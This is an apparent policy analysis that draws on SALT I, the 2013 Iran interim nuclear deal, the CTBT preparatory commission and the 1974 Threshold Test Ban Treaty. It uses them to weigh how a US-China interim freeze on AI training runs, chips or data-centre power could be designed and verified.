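The Soviet Union was deploying about 200 land-based missiles a year, according to FAS's *SALT 1*, while the United States had added none since 1967. Kissinger's staff projected that without an agreement the Soviet Union could have 80 to 85 modern missile submarines in five years, compared with the 62 the agreement would allow. The United States had no plans for more land-based launchers and could not have a new type of submarine ready before 1978, so it was giving up nothing it was about to build. The staff conceded that the Soviet Union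 might have been planning to stop at its existing number of land-based missiles anyway.

The United States also kept several advantages that the agreement did not limit. It had more warheads, quieter submarines, and about 450 B-52 bombers against roughly 190 Soviet heavy bombers. An official Department of Defense history attributes the unequal ceilings to this technological lead.

The unequal 1972 numbers were temporary, and would have been much harder to defend in a permanent treaty. Under Article VII, the terms were not to prejudice any later agreement. When the two countries' leaders met at Vladivostok in 1974, they said the next agreement would rest on "equality and equal security", according to the Atomic Archive's *Vladivostok Agreement*.

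The National Institute for Public Policy (2022) points out that comparing the deal with a future without one ignores where the two sides stood when the talks began. During the talks, the Soviet Union's land-based force grew from around 1,000 missiles to around 1,500, and the freeze let it keep the gain. A freeze at existing levels rewards whoever builds fastest during the negotiations. Negotiators of an AI freeze could reduce this incentive by using a past date as the baseline.

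### Verification and the end of the five years

Neither side could inspect the other's territory, so both relied on national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, sensors and other remote methods of checking. Each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites and not to hide its launchers. Silos suited this approach because they are large, fixed and slow to build. The Standing Consultative Commission, which the ABM Treaty created, handled questions about compliance.

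The limits of remote checking were also part of the reason the freeze left out missiles with several independently aimed warheads, known as MIRVs. According to Kissinger's staff, the United States wanted to ban their testing and deployment. The Soviet Union proposed limiting production and deployment instead, but refused the on-site inspections needed to check production.

Under Article VII, both countries had to keep negotiating. The United States also warned that it might have grounds to leave the ABM Treaty if they had no fuller agreement within five years. At Vladivostok the two leaders expected to finish in 1975, but the talks were still going on in May 1977. The Department of State's *Editorial Note* records that Secretary of State Cyrus Vance then gave up the idea of another interim agreement and accepted a Soviet proposal for a protocol to the new treaty.

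The freeze was due to expire on 3 October 1977. On 23 September the United States announced that it would keep to the terms while the talks continued, provided that the Soviet Union did the same. The Soviet government made a matching statement two days later. The legal duty ended on schedule, but the freeze continued as a political commitment. The two countries signed the replacement, SALT II, in June 1979 after seven years of negotiation, two more than the agreement had allowed for.

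### What grew under the ceiling

The freeze held down the number of Soviet land-based launchers, which fell slightly, but warheads multiplied because a single launcher could hold a missile with several warheads. The American Minuteman III carried up to three, and the submarine-launched Poseidon carried about ten.

The end-of-year estimates below come from Norris, Arkin and Cochran, in *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces 1946-1987*.

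| | US, 1972 | US, 1977 | USSR, 1972 | USSR, 1977 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Land-based launchers | 1,054 | 1,054 | 1,547 | 1,433 |
| Warheads on land-based missiles | 1,644 | 2,144 | 1,547 | 2,363 |
| Warheads on submarine missiles | 2,384 | 4,832 | 458 | 1,311 |
| All missile warheads | 4,028 | 6,976 | 2,005 | 3,674 |

American missile warheads increased by 73 percent and Soviet ones by 83 percent. Pentagon figures, which include bomber weapons, show slower growth. By its count, the American total rose from 5,700 warheads in mid-1972 to 8,400 in September 1977, and the Soviet total from 2,500 to 3,300. The Pentagon's published estimates were generally low, partly because officials did not want to reveal war plans or intelligence sources. In *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces 1945-1996*, Norris and Cochran (1997) later raised the Soviet total for 1977 from 4,242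 to 4,518, with bombers included. All of these counts show substantial growth on both sides.

The freeze did not cause this growth. The United States had put its first Minuteman III on alert in August 1970, almost two years before the signing. More generally, the Congressional Research Service observes that Cold War arms control agreements rarely forced either side to change its planned nuclear forces much.

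Critics had warned that the Soviet Union could catch up in MIRVs while the United States could not catch up in launchers, and they were partly right. Until the end of 1974, Soviet land-based missiles counted as one warhead each. The Soviet Union then began deploying MIRVs, and by the end of 1980 it had 5,002 warheads on 1,398 land-based launchers. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, attributes the Soviet build-up to MIRVs, which SALT I had not constrained and SALT II limited only moderately. So the technological lead that made the unequal ceilings acceptable in 1972 was shrinking before the five-year agreement expired.

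The freeze also did not cover bombers or mobile missile launchers. The United States declared that deploying mobile launchers would be inconsistent with the agreement's objectives, but the Soviet Union never accepted this as a limit.

Neither country was allowed to convert launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones, but they could not agree on what "heavy" meant. The United States announced its own definition. The Soviet Union later replaced many of its light SS-11s with the SS-19, a considerably larger missile with up to six warheads. Americans who objected could cite only their own government's definition. An AI freeze could fail in the same way if the two governments used a term such as "training run" without agreeing whether it included the reinforcement learning that follows pre-training.

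### The 2013 freeze with Iran

The Joint Plan of Action of November 2013 was a much shorter freeze with much closer monitoring. Iran reached it with the United States, China, Russia, France, Germany and the United Kingdom, who wanted to stop Iran's nuclear programme from advancing while they negotiated a lasting deal. It was a political commitment, so it did not need ratification. It still took 57 days to start because the governments had to settle the technical details.

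For six months from 20 January 2014, Iran would stop enriching uranium above 5 percent. It would dilute or convert its stock of uranium enriched to nearly 20 percent, which was much closer to weapons grade. It would install no more centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) and halt its main work on a reactor at Arak that could have produced plutonium. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could visit the two enrichment plants every day.

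In exchange, Iran received about $4.2 billion of its own frozen oil revenue in instalments, along with the suspension of some sanctions on petrochemicals, precious metals and cars. The main oil and banking sanctions stayed in place. The instalments gave Iran a reason to keep complying, since it would lose the next payment if it stopped.

Six months was not long enough to negotiate the fuller deal, so the governments extended the plan in July 2014, again that November, and then several times by a few days in the summer of 2015. They reached the deal on 14 July 2015, and the interim limits stayed in place until it took effect in January 2016. The freeze planned for six months lasted almost two years, and the IAEA regularly reported that Iran was carrying out its main commitments.

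The plan left gaps, as the 1972 agreement had. Iran kept researching more advanced centrifuges and could keep enriching uranium up to 5 percent, as long as its stock in gas form was no larger at the end of each period than at the start. The stock rose during each period, and Iran had to convert the excess before the deadline. But the freeze covered the material and machines that mattered most for building a bomb quickly, whereas SALT I did not cover the main thing the superpowers were adding. Daily access for inspectors made the freeze possible.

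The bargain with Iran would be harder to copy for AI. Iran froze its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief, whereas the United States and China would both have to halt some of their AI work. If the United States offered to loosen its controls on chip exports, it would increase the computing power that the freeze was meant to hold constant.

### What an AI freeze could cover

An interim version of the example agreement could drop most of its duties and keep a simpler training limit. Governments could set the limit at the size of the largest known training run, about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, instead of 10^24 FLOP. No developer would have to go back to smaller runs, so the interim agreement would be much easier to sign. But it would do much less than MIRI wants, because dozens of developers could keep training larger models until they reached the limit.

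Better training data and algorithms would still raise capabilities under such a limit, as Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. Governments could instead freeze the stock of AI chips or the electrical power of data centres. Both are easier to check but less closely connected to what models can do.

| What governments freeze | How another state could check it | What could grow anyway |
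| --- | --- | --- |
| The size of training runs | Inspectors or developers' records, with little visible from outside | Algorithms, training data, the number of copies in use |
| The stock of AI chips | Factory output, sales records and customs data, with gaps for smuggled chips | The share of chips used for training, the length of runs |
| Data-centre power | Satellite images and electricity records | Computing done per watt, the share of power used for training |

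Data-centre power is the closest match to missile silos, because large sites are fixed and hard to hide. Epoch AI already estimates the power of individual data centres from satellite images of their cooling equipment. The two governments could copy the 1972 ban on deliberate concealment by promising not to cover that equipment or disguise a site's power supply.

However, a power freeze would have the same main weakness as the 1972 agreement. Satellites can show a data centre's size but not whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. A developer could switch its chips from answering questions to training without changing the building. It could also replace old chips with new ones that do more arithmetic per watt, as the superpowers put better missiles in existing silos.

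A ban on starting new data centres would also take effect slowly if companies could finish those already under construction, as the 1972 rule allowed for silos. A gigawatt site typically takes about two years to build, so a two-year ban would expire before it had delayed many openings. Finke gives much shorter times for the fastest projects (12 months for a planned gigawatt site and around four months for one large data centre), so a ban would affect those sooner. To work quickly, a freeze would need to stop companies from switching on new capacity, and companies that had already spent billions on half-finished sites would fight it.

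The best quick option is probably for both governments to limit training runs and data-centre power at the same time. Each would declare that no training run in its country would exceed an agreed size, and neither would allow new data-centre power capacity above an agreed amount. Satellites could check the power limit reasonably well. Until inspectors arrived, the limit on training runs would depend mostly on trust, whistleblowers and intelligence, but the power limit would restrict how far a government could secretly exceed it.

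China would probably have to accept lower numbers this time, because the United States has far more AI computing power. China has no obvious technological lead to compensate, and Finke puts its best models about seven months behind American ones. But Beijing could borrow Kissinger's argument and compare the freeze with what would happen if American companies kept building. A freeze that halted faster American growth might suit China even at unequal levels, especially if it was temporary, but the same argument would make it unpopular in Washington.

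### Whether the freeze should have an end date

An end date makes an agreement easier to sign. Neither government has to decide in advance how safe AI must become before the limits can loosen, and each can tell opponents at home that the restrictions will lapse unless it chooses to renew them. Finke rates a fixed time limit highly on precedent and on how easily everyone can verify that it has expired, but poorly on accuracy, because reaching the date is no evidence that AI has become safer.

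The main objection is that companies can prepare to race once the limits expire. If developers were confident that governments would not renew the agreement, they could spend its last months buying chips, building data centres and planning large training runs. Finke suggests that negotiators might have to restrict these preparations too, which would make the agreement harder to enforce. Companies can also concentrate their lobbying against renewal around a known expiry date.

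The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited new battleships to 35,000 tons. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave, and the limits ended two years later. Japanese designers had already started work in 1934 on the Yamato, a battleship almost twice the permitted size, and builders laid its keel in November 1937. Still, Finke counts the treaty as a relative success, and it restrained the major navies for well over a decade.

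American officials also had the end of SALT I in mind when they planned new weapons. Kissinger's staff expected a new missile submarine to be ready, and a new bomber, the B-1, to be nearly ready, when the five-year agreement expired. They thought this would encourage the Soviet Union to negotiate. But President Carter cancelled the B-1 in 1977, and the first of the new submarines did not go on patrol until 1982. AI companies would be more likely to have new models ready when an interim agreement expired, because they can train a model in months.

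The danger when an interim agreement expires depends on what it freezes. If it limits training runs but not chips, and the world's stock of AI computing power keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock would be about 1.6 times as large after six months and nearly 100 times as large after five years. Real growth would probably be slower, because companies that could not train bigger models would want fewer chips, though they would still buy many to run their existing models. When a long freeze of this kind ended, developers could immediately start training runs far larger than any before. A freeze that also covered data-centre power could safely last longer.

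Finke recommends an interim agreement lasting five years. In that time, a new organisation would work out conditions, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society, under which governments could relax the limits. If the parties had not agreed on those conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement for two more or let it expire. This reverses the approach of the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members began with research and left binding limits for later. Finke would impose the limits immediately because AI moves much faster than ozone loss.

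Five years is a reasonable period for working out safety conditions, but a long time to leave technical limits unchanged. The arrangement also depends on the governments agreeing when the period ends, which is when the country that expects to win a race has the most to gain from refusing. Under Finke's proposal, that country would only have to withhold its consent.

A country could also leave earlier on four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it. Finke chose this period with a scenario in mind where a state outside the agreement suddenly acquires enough chips to compete. Members would need to respond before that state finished a data centre, which can take as little as four months. The short notice period is sensible protection against outsiders, but it gives members little warning about each other. If China or the United States gave notice, the other would have only four months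 to react to plans that might have been under way for much longer. By comparison, SALT I required six months' notice when new weapons took years to build.

A shorter term with automatic renewal would reduce the danger of a sudden end. For example, the freeze could last a year and then renew every six months unless a government objected in writing. If talks dragged on, governments would not need to negotiate an extension, and one that wanted to race would have to take public responsibility for ending the freeze. Regular renewals would also let negotiators update the technical limits. However, each renewal date would bring more lobbying and another chance for the arrangement to collapse.

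The United States and China already manage part of their trade dispute through short renewals of a truce. At their September 2026 summit in Washington, their leaders extended it by two months, as Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. They also agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and scheduled an AI dialogue for November, but neither step limits what developers can build.

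## Monitoring bodies that work before the treaty is in force

States that have signed a treaty can start building its organisation before they ratify. They usually do this through a preparatory commission, which hires staff, writes procedures and buys equipment so that verification can begin as soon as the treaty enters into force. The commission for the nuclear test ban treaty (CTBT) also monitors for tests, and has detected all six that North Korea has announced, although the treaty is still not in force after thirty years.

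A similar body could begin counting AI chips and data centres soon after governments signed the example agreement. Finding out what the chips were being used for would be much harder, because inspectors would need access to the data centres, and governments tend to withhold access until a treaty binds everyone.

### How the signatories set it up

On 19 November 1996, eight weeks after the CTBT opened for signature, its signatories met in New York and approved the commission's founding text, the CTBTO's *Resolution Establishing the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization* (1996). CTBTO is the name of the permanent organisation the treaty would create, but people also use it for the commission because the permanent organisation doesn't exist yet.

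The signatories created a separate organisation and agreed to pay for it, so it could start work however long ratification took. This was not provisional application, because they did not agree to apply the test ban early.

The resolution gave the commission standing as an international organisation, with the power to make its own agreements. It needs that power because the treaty places monitoring stations in 89 countries, and the commission has to settle matters such as customs duties and maintenance with each host. By the end of 2025, according to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), 50 of the 89 had signed such an agreement and 42 of the agreements were in force. In the other countries the commission relies on less formal arrangements.

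Every state that signs the treaty becomes a member of the commission, whether or not it ratifies. Members pay according to the scale the United Nations uses for its own budget, and a state more than a year behind on payments normally loses its vote. The commission tries to decide by consensus. If it can't, the chair delays the vote for 24 hours to allow more talks. Two-thirds of the members present and voting can then decide a matter of substance.

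The commission's main task is to have the verification system ready on the day the treaty enters into force. The resolution also allows "provisional operation as necessary" of the monitoring stations and the data centre in Vienna before then, and this phrase is the legal basis for all the monitoring the network has done so far. The commission may not carry out on-site inspections, but it may prepare for them by writing a manual, testing equipment and training inspectors. The resolution sets no date for the commission to close. It will close when the treaty's parties hold their first conference, and its staff functions, property and debts will pass to the permanent organisation.

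### A slow start

The commission's first session, from 20 to 22 November 1996, ended without any substantive decision. Johnson (1996) reports in *First Preparatory Commission Meeting of the CTBTO* that more than 100 states attended, expecting to approve a four-month budget of just under $4 million and appoint a German diplomat, Wolfgang Hoffmann, to run the secretariat. Nobody opposed Hoffmann, but the states could not agree on the jobs below his.

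Russia refused to approve Hoffmann or the budget, even provisionally, until the others confirmed which countries would get the senior posts. Brazil objected to rubber-stamping a deal that the powerful states had made in private. The chair found a compromise that both could accept, but Iran blocked it because its delegation had no instructions to agree, and by then the session was out of time. Some delegates also questioned the need to hurry, since India's refusal to sign made the treaty unlikely to enter into force soon.

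Members met again in March 1997, and the secretariat opened in Vienna on 17 March, about four months after the resolution. That delay matters little for a treaty that has waited thirty years to enter into force, but it would be a large part of the wait for an AI agreement that took ten months, as New START did. Negotiators could avoid most of the delay by agreeing on the secretariat's budget, head and senior posts before the signing.

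### The network today

By July 2026, when Tonga ratified, the treaty had 188 signatories and 179 ratifications, according to the CTBTO (2026). Nine of the 44 required ratifications are still missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023.

| | Figure | Date |
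| --- | --- | --- |
| Certified monitoring facilities | 307 of 337 | July 2026 |
| Ratifications among the 44 required states | 35 | July 2026 |
| Staff on fixed-term appointments | 325 | 31 December 2025 |
| Yearly budget, counting one euro as one dollar | $139.3 million | 2025 and 2026 |
| Total budgets since 1997 | About $3.1 billion | End of 2025 |

The 337 facilities are 321 stations and 16 laboratories. Most stations record waves that an explosion sends through the ground, the ocean or the air, and analysts compare arrival times at different stations to locate the source. These recordings don't always show whether an explosion was nuclear or chemical, so the network also has 80 planned radionuclide stations, which sample the air for radioactive particles and in some cases radioactive gases. All the data goes to Vienna, where the commission's staff analyse it and pass it on. About 2,000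 people in 153 countries have access, according to the CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025).

The United States and China both host stations, although neither has ratified the treaty. As recently as 2025, the commission certified a station in China that detects very low-frequency sound.

Funding is becoming a problem for the commission. Its members froze its budget for 2026 and 2027 in cash terms, which means a cut after inflation, while some of the equipment is nearing the end of its life. Members are also paying more slowly. By the end of 2025 they had paid about 84 percent of that year's contributions, down from about 95 percent a year earlier. *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (The Brussels Times, August 2026) reported that funding problems were threatening the monitoring work.

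### North Korea's six tests

North Korea tested nuclear weapons underground six times between 2006 and 2017, and the network detected all six tests. The network was far from complete during the first test but still located the explosion.

| | First test, October 2006 | Sixth test, September 2017 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seismic magnitude | 4.08 | 6.07 |
| Stations that contributed to the location | 22 | 189 |
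| Area within which analysts placed the test | 880 square kilometres | 109 square kilometres |

The magnitude scale is logarithmic, so the sixth test shook the ground about a hundred times as hard as the first. Some of the improvement in accuracy came from the larger explosion and some from the additional stations.

The commission shared the raw data with signatories in near real time and sent them results reviewed by its analysts within the set deadlines. It reported magnitudes but did not convert them into explosive yields, which would have required assumptions about the rock and the depth of the test. Outside experts mostly estimated the first test at below one kiloton and the sixth at well above 100 kilotons.

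These results are impressive for an organisation whose only official purpose is to prepare for the treaty. But North Korea announced its tests rather than denying them, so nobody had to prove that they had happened.

### The 2026 dispute over China

In a speech to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva on 6 February 2026, the US under secretary of state for arms control accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and preparing for others with yields in the hundreds of tons (DiNanno, 2026, *Statement by U.S. Under Secretary of State*). He said China had concealed its testing by "decoupling", which means setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity that muffles the shock. He gave no supporting data in the speech.

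The commission's head replied the same day in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (Floyd, 2026). He said the network could detect explosions of roughly 500 tonnes of TNT or more, about 3 percent of the Hiroshima bomb. He added that it had detected nothing on that date that looked like a nuclear test, and that more detailed analysis had not changed this finding.

China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, said Floyd's statement showed that the accusation was "completely groundless", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna* (2026). He accused the United States of inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. But if the network can't reliably identify explosions below 500 tonnes, the lack of a detection doesn't rule out a smaller one.

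On 17 February a second American official gave a time and a magnitude of 2.75 for the alleged test. In a fuller statement that day, Floyd (2026) said the network had recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, at that time. Both were far below the 500-tonne level, and the commission could not say with confidence what had caused them from this data alone. The next day a Kremlin spokesman denied that either Russia or China had carried out any nuclear tests, as reported in Internazionale's *Kremlin says neither China nor Russia have carried out secret nuclear tests* (2026).

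Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, reported that the independent Norwegian seismology institute NORSAR had also found a small signal from the region of China's old test site at Lop Nur. The signal's pattern could be consistent with an explosion, but an earthquake can look similar when only one good station has recorded it. NORSAR said it could neither confirm nor refute the American claim.

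Decoupling makes such cases harder. The most effective decoupling on record, in a salt dome, reduced a test's apparent yield by a factor of 70. The US National Academies of Sciences expected a factor of 20 to 40 in hard rock, such as China has used at Lop Nur. A 400-tonne explosion there would then look like one of 10 to 20 tonnes. The network can sometimes find explosions that small at a known test site by comparing new signals with records of earlier tests there, but detection isn't guaranteed.

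An inspection team might have learned more by looking for signs such as radioactive gas or a collapsed cavity. The treaty allows inspections only after it enters into force, and even then 30 of the 51 members of its executive council would have to approve each one. By 2026 the evidence would have been nearly six years old. PISM (2026), a Polish foreign policy institute, takes the American claim fairly seriously because authorised members of Congress have not disputed the intelligence behind it. It still concludes that the lack of inspections and the passage of time make the dispute hard to resolve objectively.

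The commission could not rule on the matter because it has no power to find a state in breach. It supplies data, and governments judge for themselves whether others are complying. This arrangement probably makes the commission easier for rivals to accept, but in 2026 it also let each government draw the conclusion it preferred.

In October 2025 Floyd (2025) said in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* that the network "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere on the planet". That claim did not help when he had to explain the 500-tonne limit less than four months later. A monitoring body is more likely to be believed during a dispute if it has already published its limits prominently.

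The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) recommends that nuclear-armed states agree on voluntary measures at their test sites to show that they are not testing in secret. Campaigners suggested this in 2005, and some governments called it premature. The CTBT does not prevent a government from inviting foreign experts to visit its test sites, so the main obstacle is that few governments want to.

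### Monitoring or moratoria

No state that signed the CTBT has openly tested a nuclear weapon since. The monitoring network can't have been the original reason, because the major powers stopped testing before it existed. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, the United Kingdom in 1991, the United States in 1992, and France and China in 1996. The commission's secretariat opened in 1997. Each of these states had adopted a moratorium, a promise to stop testing for the time being.

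Detection also did not stop states determined to test. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea kept testing after five detections. Lederer reports Floyd's count of fewer than a dozen test explosions in the past three decades, compared with more than 2,000 since 1945. States that had not signed the treaty carried out all the known tests in those three decades.

Russia's behaviour in 2023 also suggests that the moratoria matter more than the treaty's legal mechanisms. The United Nations' *Russian Federation* (2023), a notice to the treaty's members, records that Russia withdrew its ratification on 3 November. According to TASS's *Russia intends to continue to comply with nuclear test moratorium*, the Russian foreign ministry said that day that Russia would remain a signatory, stay in the commission and not resume testing. Because membership of the commission depends on signature,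 Russia kept its vote and its access to the data. But its promise not to test is conditional. In *Statement by Ambassador Gennady Gatilov* (2026), its ambassador in Geneva said that Russia would respond in kind if the United States tested.

Governments can abandon a moratorium as easily as they adopt one. Deep Cuts' *Preserving the Test Moratorium* (2026) cites reports that officials in the first Trump administration debated a new nuclear test in 2020, hoping to gain leverage in talks with Russia and China. They did not go ahead with the test.

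The best argument for the network is that it limits what a secret test could achieve. According to the National Academies report that Liang cites, explosions below 100 tonnes are useful mainly for safety tests and for simple, low-yield weapons, while tests between 100 tonnes and one kiloton could help a country pursue better designs. A government that wants to be sure of escaping detection must therefore either stay in the range where it learns least or accept the expense and uncertainty of decoupling. A country building its first nuclear weapons may be unable to hide its tests even then. Floyd argued in an interview covered by Ukrainska Pravda's *Head of nuclear test ban body issues warning to US and Russia* (2026) that such a country would have to test its weapons, and "it will be known to all".

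The serious accusations all concern very small explosions, which is also suggestive. The United States says that Russia, too, has carried out tests that broke its moratorium. Nobody accuses a signatory of testing above 500 tonnes, where the network works well. That could be because monitoring deters larger tests, but it could equally be because the established nuclear powers learned enough from earlier tests and computer simulation that they no longer need them. The available evidence is not enough to separate these explanations.

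The moratoria were probably responsible for most of the restraint, and the network made them easier to keep because governments could use it to check that the others weren't carrying out large tests. Restraint has begun to weaken where governments could not make that check. President Trump's October 2025 order to resume testing "on an equal basis" relied on claims about tests too small for the network to identify.

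### Two commissions that finished the job

Two earlier preparatory commissions handed over to the permanent organisations they had set up. These are the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes and inspects civilian nuclear work, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention.

| Commission | At work | Wait for entry into force | Main work in that time |
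| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IAEA | October 1956 to October 1957 | 9 months | Budget, headquarters, plans for the first conference |
| OPCW | February 1993 to May 1997 | 4 years 3 months | Inspection procedures, equipment, training of inspectors |
| CTBTO | Since November 1996 | Still waiting after 30 years | Building and running the monitoring network, preparing for inspections |

The IAEA's preparatory commission had eighteen member governments, worked quickly and was funded by a loan from the United Nations. It gave the new agency an office, a budget and a first programme of work, but no inspection system. The agency adopted its first inspection rules only in 1961, more than three years after it opened. A preparatory commission that concentrates on administration can therefore finish on time while verification is still years away.

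The OPCW's commission is the better example for an AI agreement because it prepared for inspections of private industry. It wrote the forms governments would use to declare their chemical plants, and it recruited and trained inspectors. Because of the convention's 180-day waiting period, the commission knew roughly six months ahead when the inspectors would have to be ready. They began work in June 1997, just over a month after the convention entered into force.

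Even so, the OPCW's commission left a list of unresolved disputes, several about the chemical industry, and the new organisation took years to settle some of them. Johnson found that several delegations came to the first CTBT session determined not to repeat the experience of setting up the OPCW, which is partly why they fought so hard over posts.

The OPCW's preparatory commission could not monitor states before the Chemical Weapons Convention was in force, because inspectors had no right to enter chemical plants and there were no declarations to check. The CTBT's preparatory commission could start monitoring before its treaty was in force because its stations measure waves and sample air that cross borders, so a state can host a station without opening a weapons laboratory.

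### An interim body for AI

The United States and China could create a preparatory commission for the example agreement on the day they sign the agreement. The commission's founding resolution could copy much of the 1996 text, including automatic membership for signatories, the legal standing to make agreements, and the power to operate systems provisionally. The commission would later become the agreement's technical body.

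The commission's most urgent job would be to start a register of AI chips without waiting for the first declarations, because recording a chip when it leaves the factory is much easier than finding it years later. From the first month, it could collect serial numbers, buyers and destinations from manufacturers whose governments told them to cooperate. It would probably need separate arrangements with China's own chipmakers, whose output outsiders know less about.

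Data-centre declarations could be voluntary at first. The commission would write the forms, build a secure database and compare early entries with satellite images and electricity records. Governments would find problems in their definitions before the declarations had legal consequences. For instance, they might disagree about whether two buildings on the same network count as one cluster, or who should declare chips that one company owns and another rents.

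The CTBT commission's exercises are a good precedent for trial inspections. The commission held full-scale mock inspections in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014, and it planned a third for Namibia in 2026 after Sri Lanka withdrew as host. It keeps a roster of about 240 trained people who could act as inspectors. An AI commission could run trials at government computing centres and at companies that volunteered. The teams would practise counting chips, matching them to the register and checking a developer's account of a training run without seeing the model's weights or customers' data. Companies will be reluctant to admit inspectors until somebody has shown that inspections can work this way.

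Research on verification would take longest. Baker, Kulp and colleagues describe six broad approaches in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). One relies on security features built into the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not been tested against a serious attempt to defeat them.

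Interviews and whistleblower schemes could start within months, because they need rules and staff more than new technology. Attached devices would need prototypes and then hostile testing by experts from both countries, since neither government would trust equipment that only the other had examined. Built-in features would probably take longest, because engineers would have to design them into a new generation of chips, and the millions of chips already in use would lack them. An interim commission could fund all this work while states were still ratifying the treaty.

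Cost should not be a serious obstacle. The CTBT commission's yearly budget would buy about 4,500 H100 chips at 2025 prices, whereas the largest known AI site has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. But a frozen budget would harm an AI monitoring body more than it harms the CTBT commission, because the number of chips to register would grow every year, while the CTBT fixes the number of monitoring facilities at 337.

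The commission's usefulness would depend on how long it had before the agreement entered into force. If it had ten months and spent four of them opening an office, it might complete the forms, some training and a partial register. If the wait were as long as START I's, it could run several rounds of trial inspections and test early monitoring devices.

### Why AI is harder to monitor from outside

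A nuclear explosion sends a signal around the world even if the state responsible doesn't cooperate, but training an AI model sends no such signal. Satellite images of a data centre don't show whether it is training a model or serving customers.

An AI commission would therefore need on-site access much earlier than the CTBT's does. The CTBT relies mainly on remote sensors, and inspectors would settle the doubtful cases. With a training cap, someone has to look inside a data centre, or at least attach a device, to learn whether its operator is complying. If signatories postponed inspections until entry into force, as the CTBT's did, the interim body could keep a useful register but could not verify compliance with the cap.

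The monitoring stations in China and the United States show that governments will accept international equipment on their soil under a treaty they have not ratified, but they are a limited precedent for monitoring AI. A device in a Chinese data centre would record activity inside China, whereas a monitoring station there mostly records what happens elsewhere, so the government can host it while revealing almost nothing about itself.

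Negotiators could still improve on the 1996 resolution by letting the commission make visits by invitation. If the United States accused a Chinese company of a forbidden training run, China could ask the commission to inspect the site and publish what it found. A guilty government would refuse to invite the commission, and nobody could force it to, but an innocent one could clear itself before the treaty entered into force. The inspection would have to happen quickly, before the evidence disappeared, so the commission would need inspectors and agreed procedures ready before the first accusation, and a rule for preserving the site's computer logs while the governments argued.

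## Observing a treaty that was never ratified

Two governments can keep to a treaty that neither has ratified if each announces that it will stay within the limits as long as the other does. The United States and the Soviet Union used this approach, observance by parallel policy, to hold their underground nuclear tests to a treaty limit for more than fourteen years. They also kept to most of SALT II, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, until late 1986.

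No law requires either government to keep its promise, and each can withdraw its statement at any time. The object-and-purpose duty in Article 18 is legally binding but forbids only extreme acts, whereas these promises cover the treaty's numerical limits and need no legislative vote. The method worked when each country could roughly check the other's conduct from a distance and gave up little by staying within the limits. A low cap on AI training would meet neither condition.

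### The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests

Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 3 July 1974. It banned underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. Both countries had tested far larger weapons. In 1971 the United States set off a device of nearly five megatons under the Alaskan island of Amchitka.

The 150-kiloton limit was to start on 31 March 1976, and in the months before then American weapons designers carried out a series of tests in Nevada well above it. AI developers who expected a cap on training would have the same incentive to complete runs above the cap before it took effect.

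President Ford sent the treaty to the Senate in July 1976, but it never came to a vote. Each government had separately announced that year that it would observe the limit until ratification. President Carter then gave priority to a complete test ban, and President Reagan wanted better verification before ratification, so the interim promises had to last much longer than planned.

Designers can't predict a bomb's yield exactly, so the negotiators had agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. This allowance did not prevent a long quarrel. In January 1984 Reagan reported to Congress that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty, though he acknowledged that the evidence was ambiguous. The Soviet government denied the charge and accused the United States of exceeding the limit.

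### How large were the Soviet tests?

American analysts could not measure a Soviet explosion directly. They recorded its seismic magnitude at distant stations and converted that into a yield with a formula of this kind:

magnitude = a + b × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

The values of a and b depend on the rock. Nevada lies above hot rock that absorbs much of the energy in seismic waves. The main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in eastern Kazakhstan, lies on old, cold rock that lets more of it through, so the same explosion looks larger from a distance. Seismologists later settled on values close to these:

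| Test site | a | b | Magnitude of a 150-kiloton test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nevada | 3.92 | 0.81 | 5.7 |
| Eastern Kazakhstan | 4.45 | 0.75 | 6.1 |

The Nevada formula would give a yield of more than 450 kilotons for a 150-kiloton Soviet test. American agencies knew about the difference and corrected for it, but experts disagreed about how large the correction should be. If the correction was too small by just a tenth of a magnitude unit, a legal 150-kiloton test would appear to be about 200 kilotons.

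Random error could also make the estimate for a single test wrong by a factor of about two in either direction. If a country tests repeatedly right at the limit, random error alone will put about half of the estimates above it. A few high readings therefore proved very little, so analysts had to look at the whole pattern of tests.

Many academic seismologists thought the official correction was too small. The CIA changed its method in 1986, which lowered its estimates of Soviet yields by around 20 percent. Two years later the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, concluded that the Soviet tests were consistent with a 150-kiloton limit. The violation charge was probably wrong, although nobody could rule out a small excess in an individual test.

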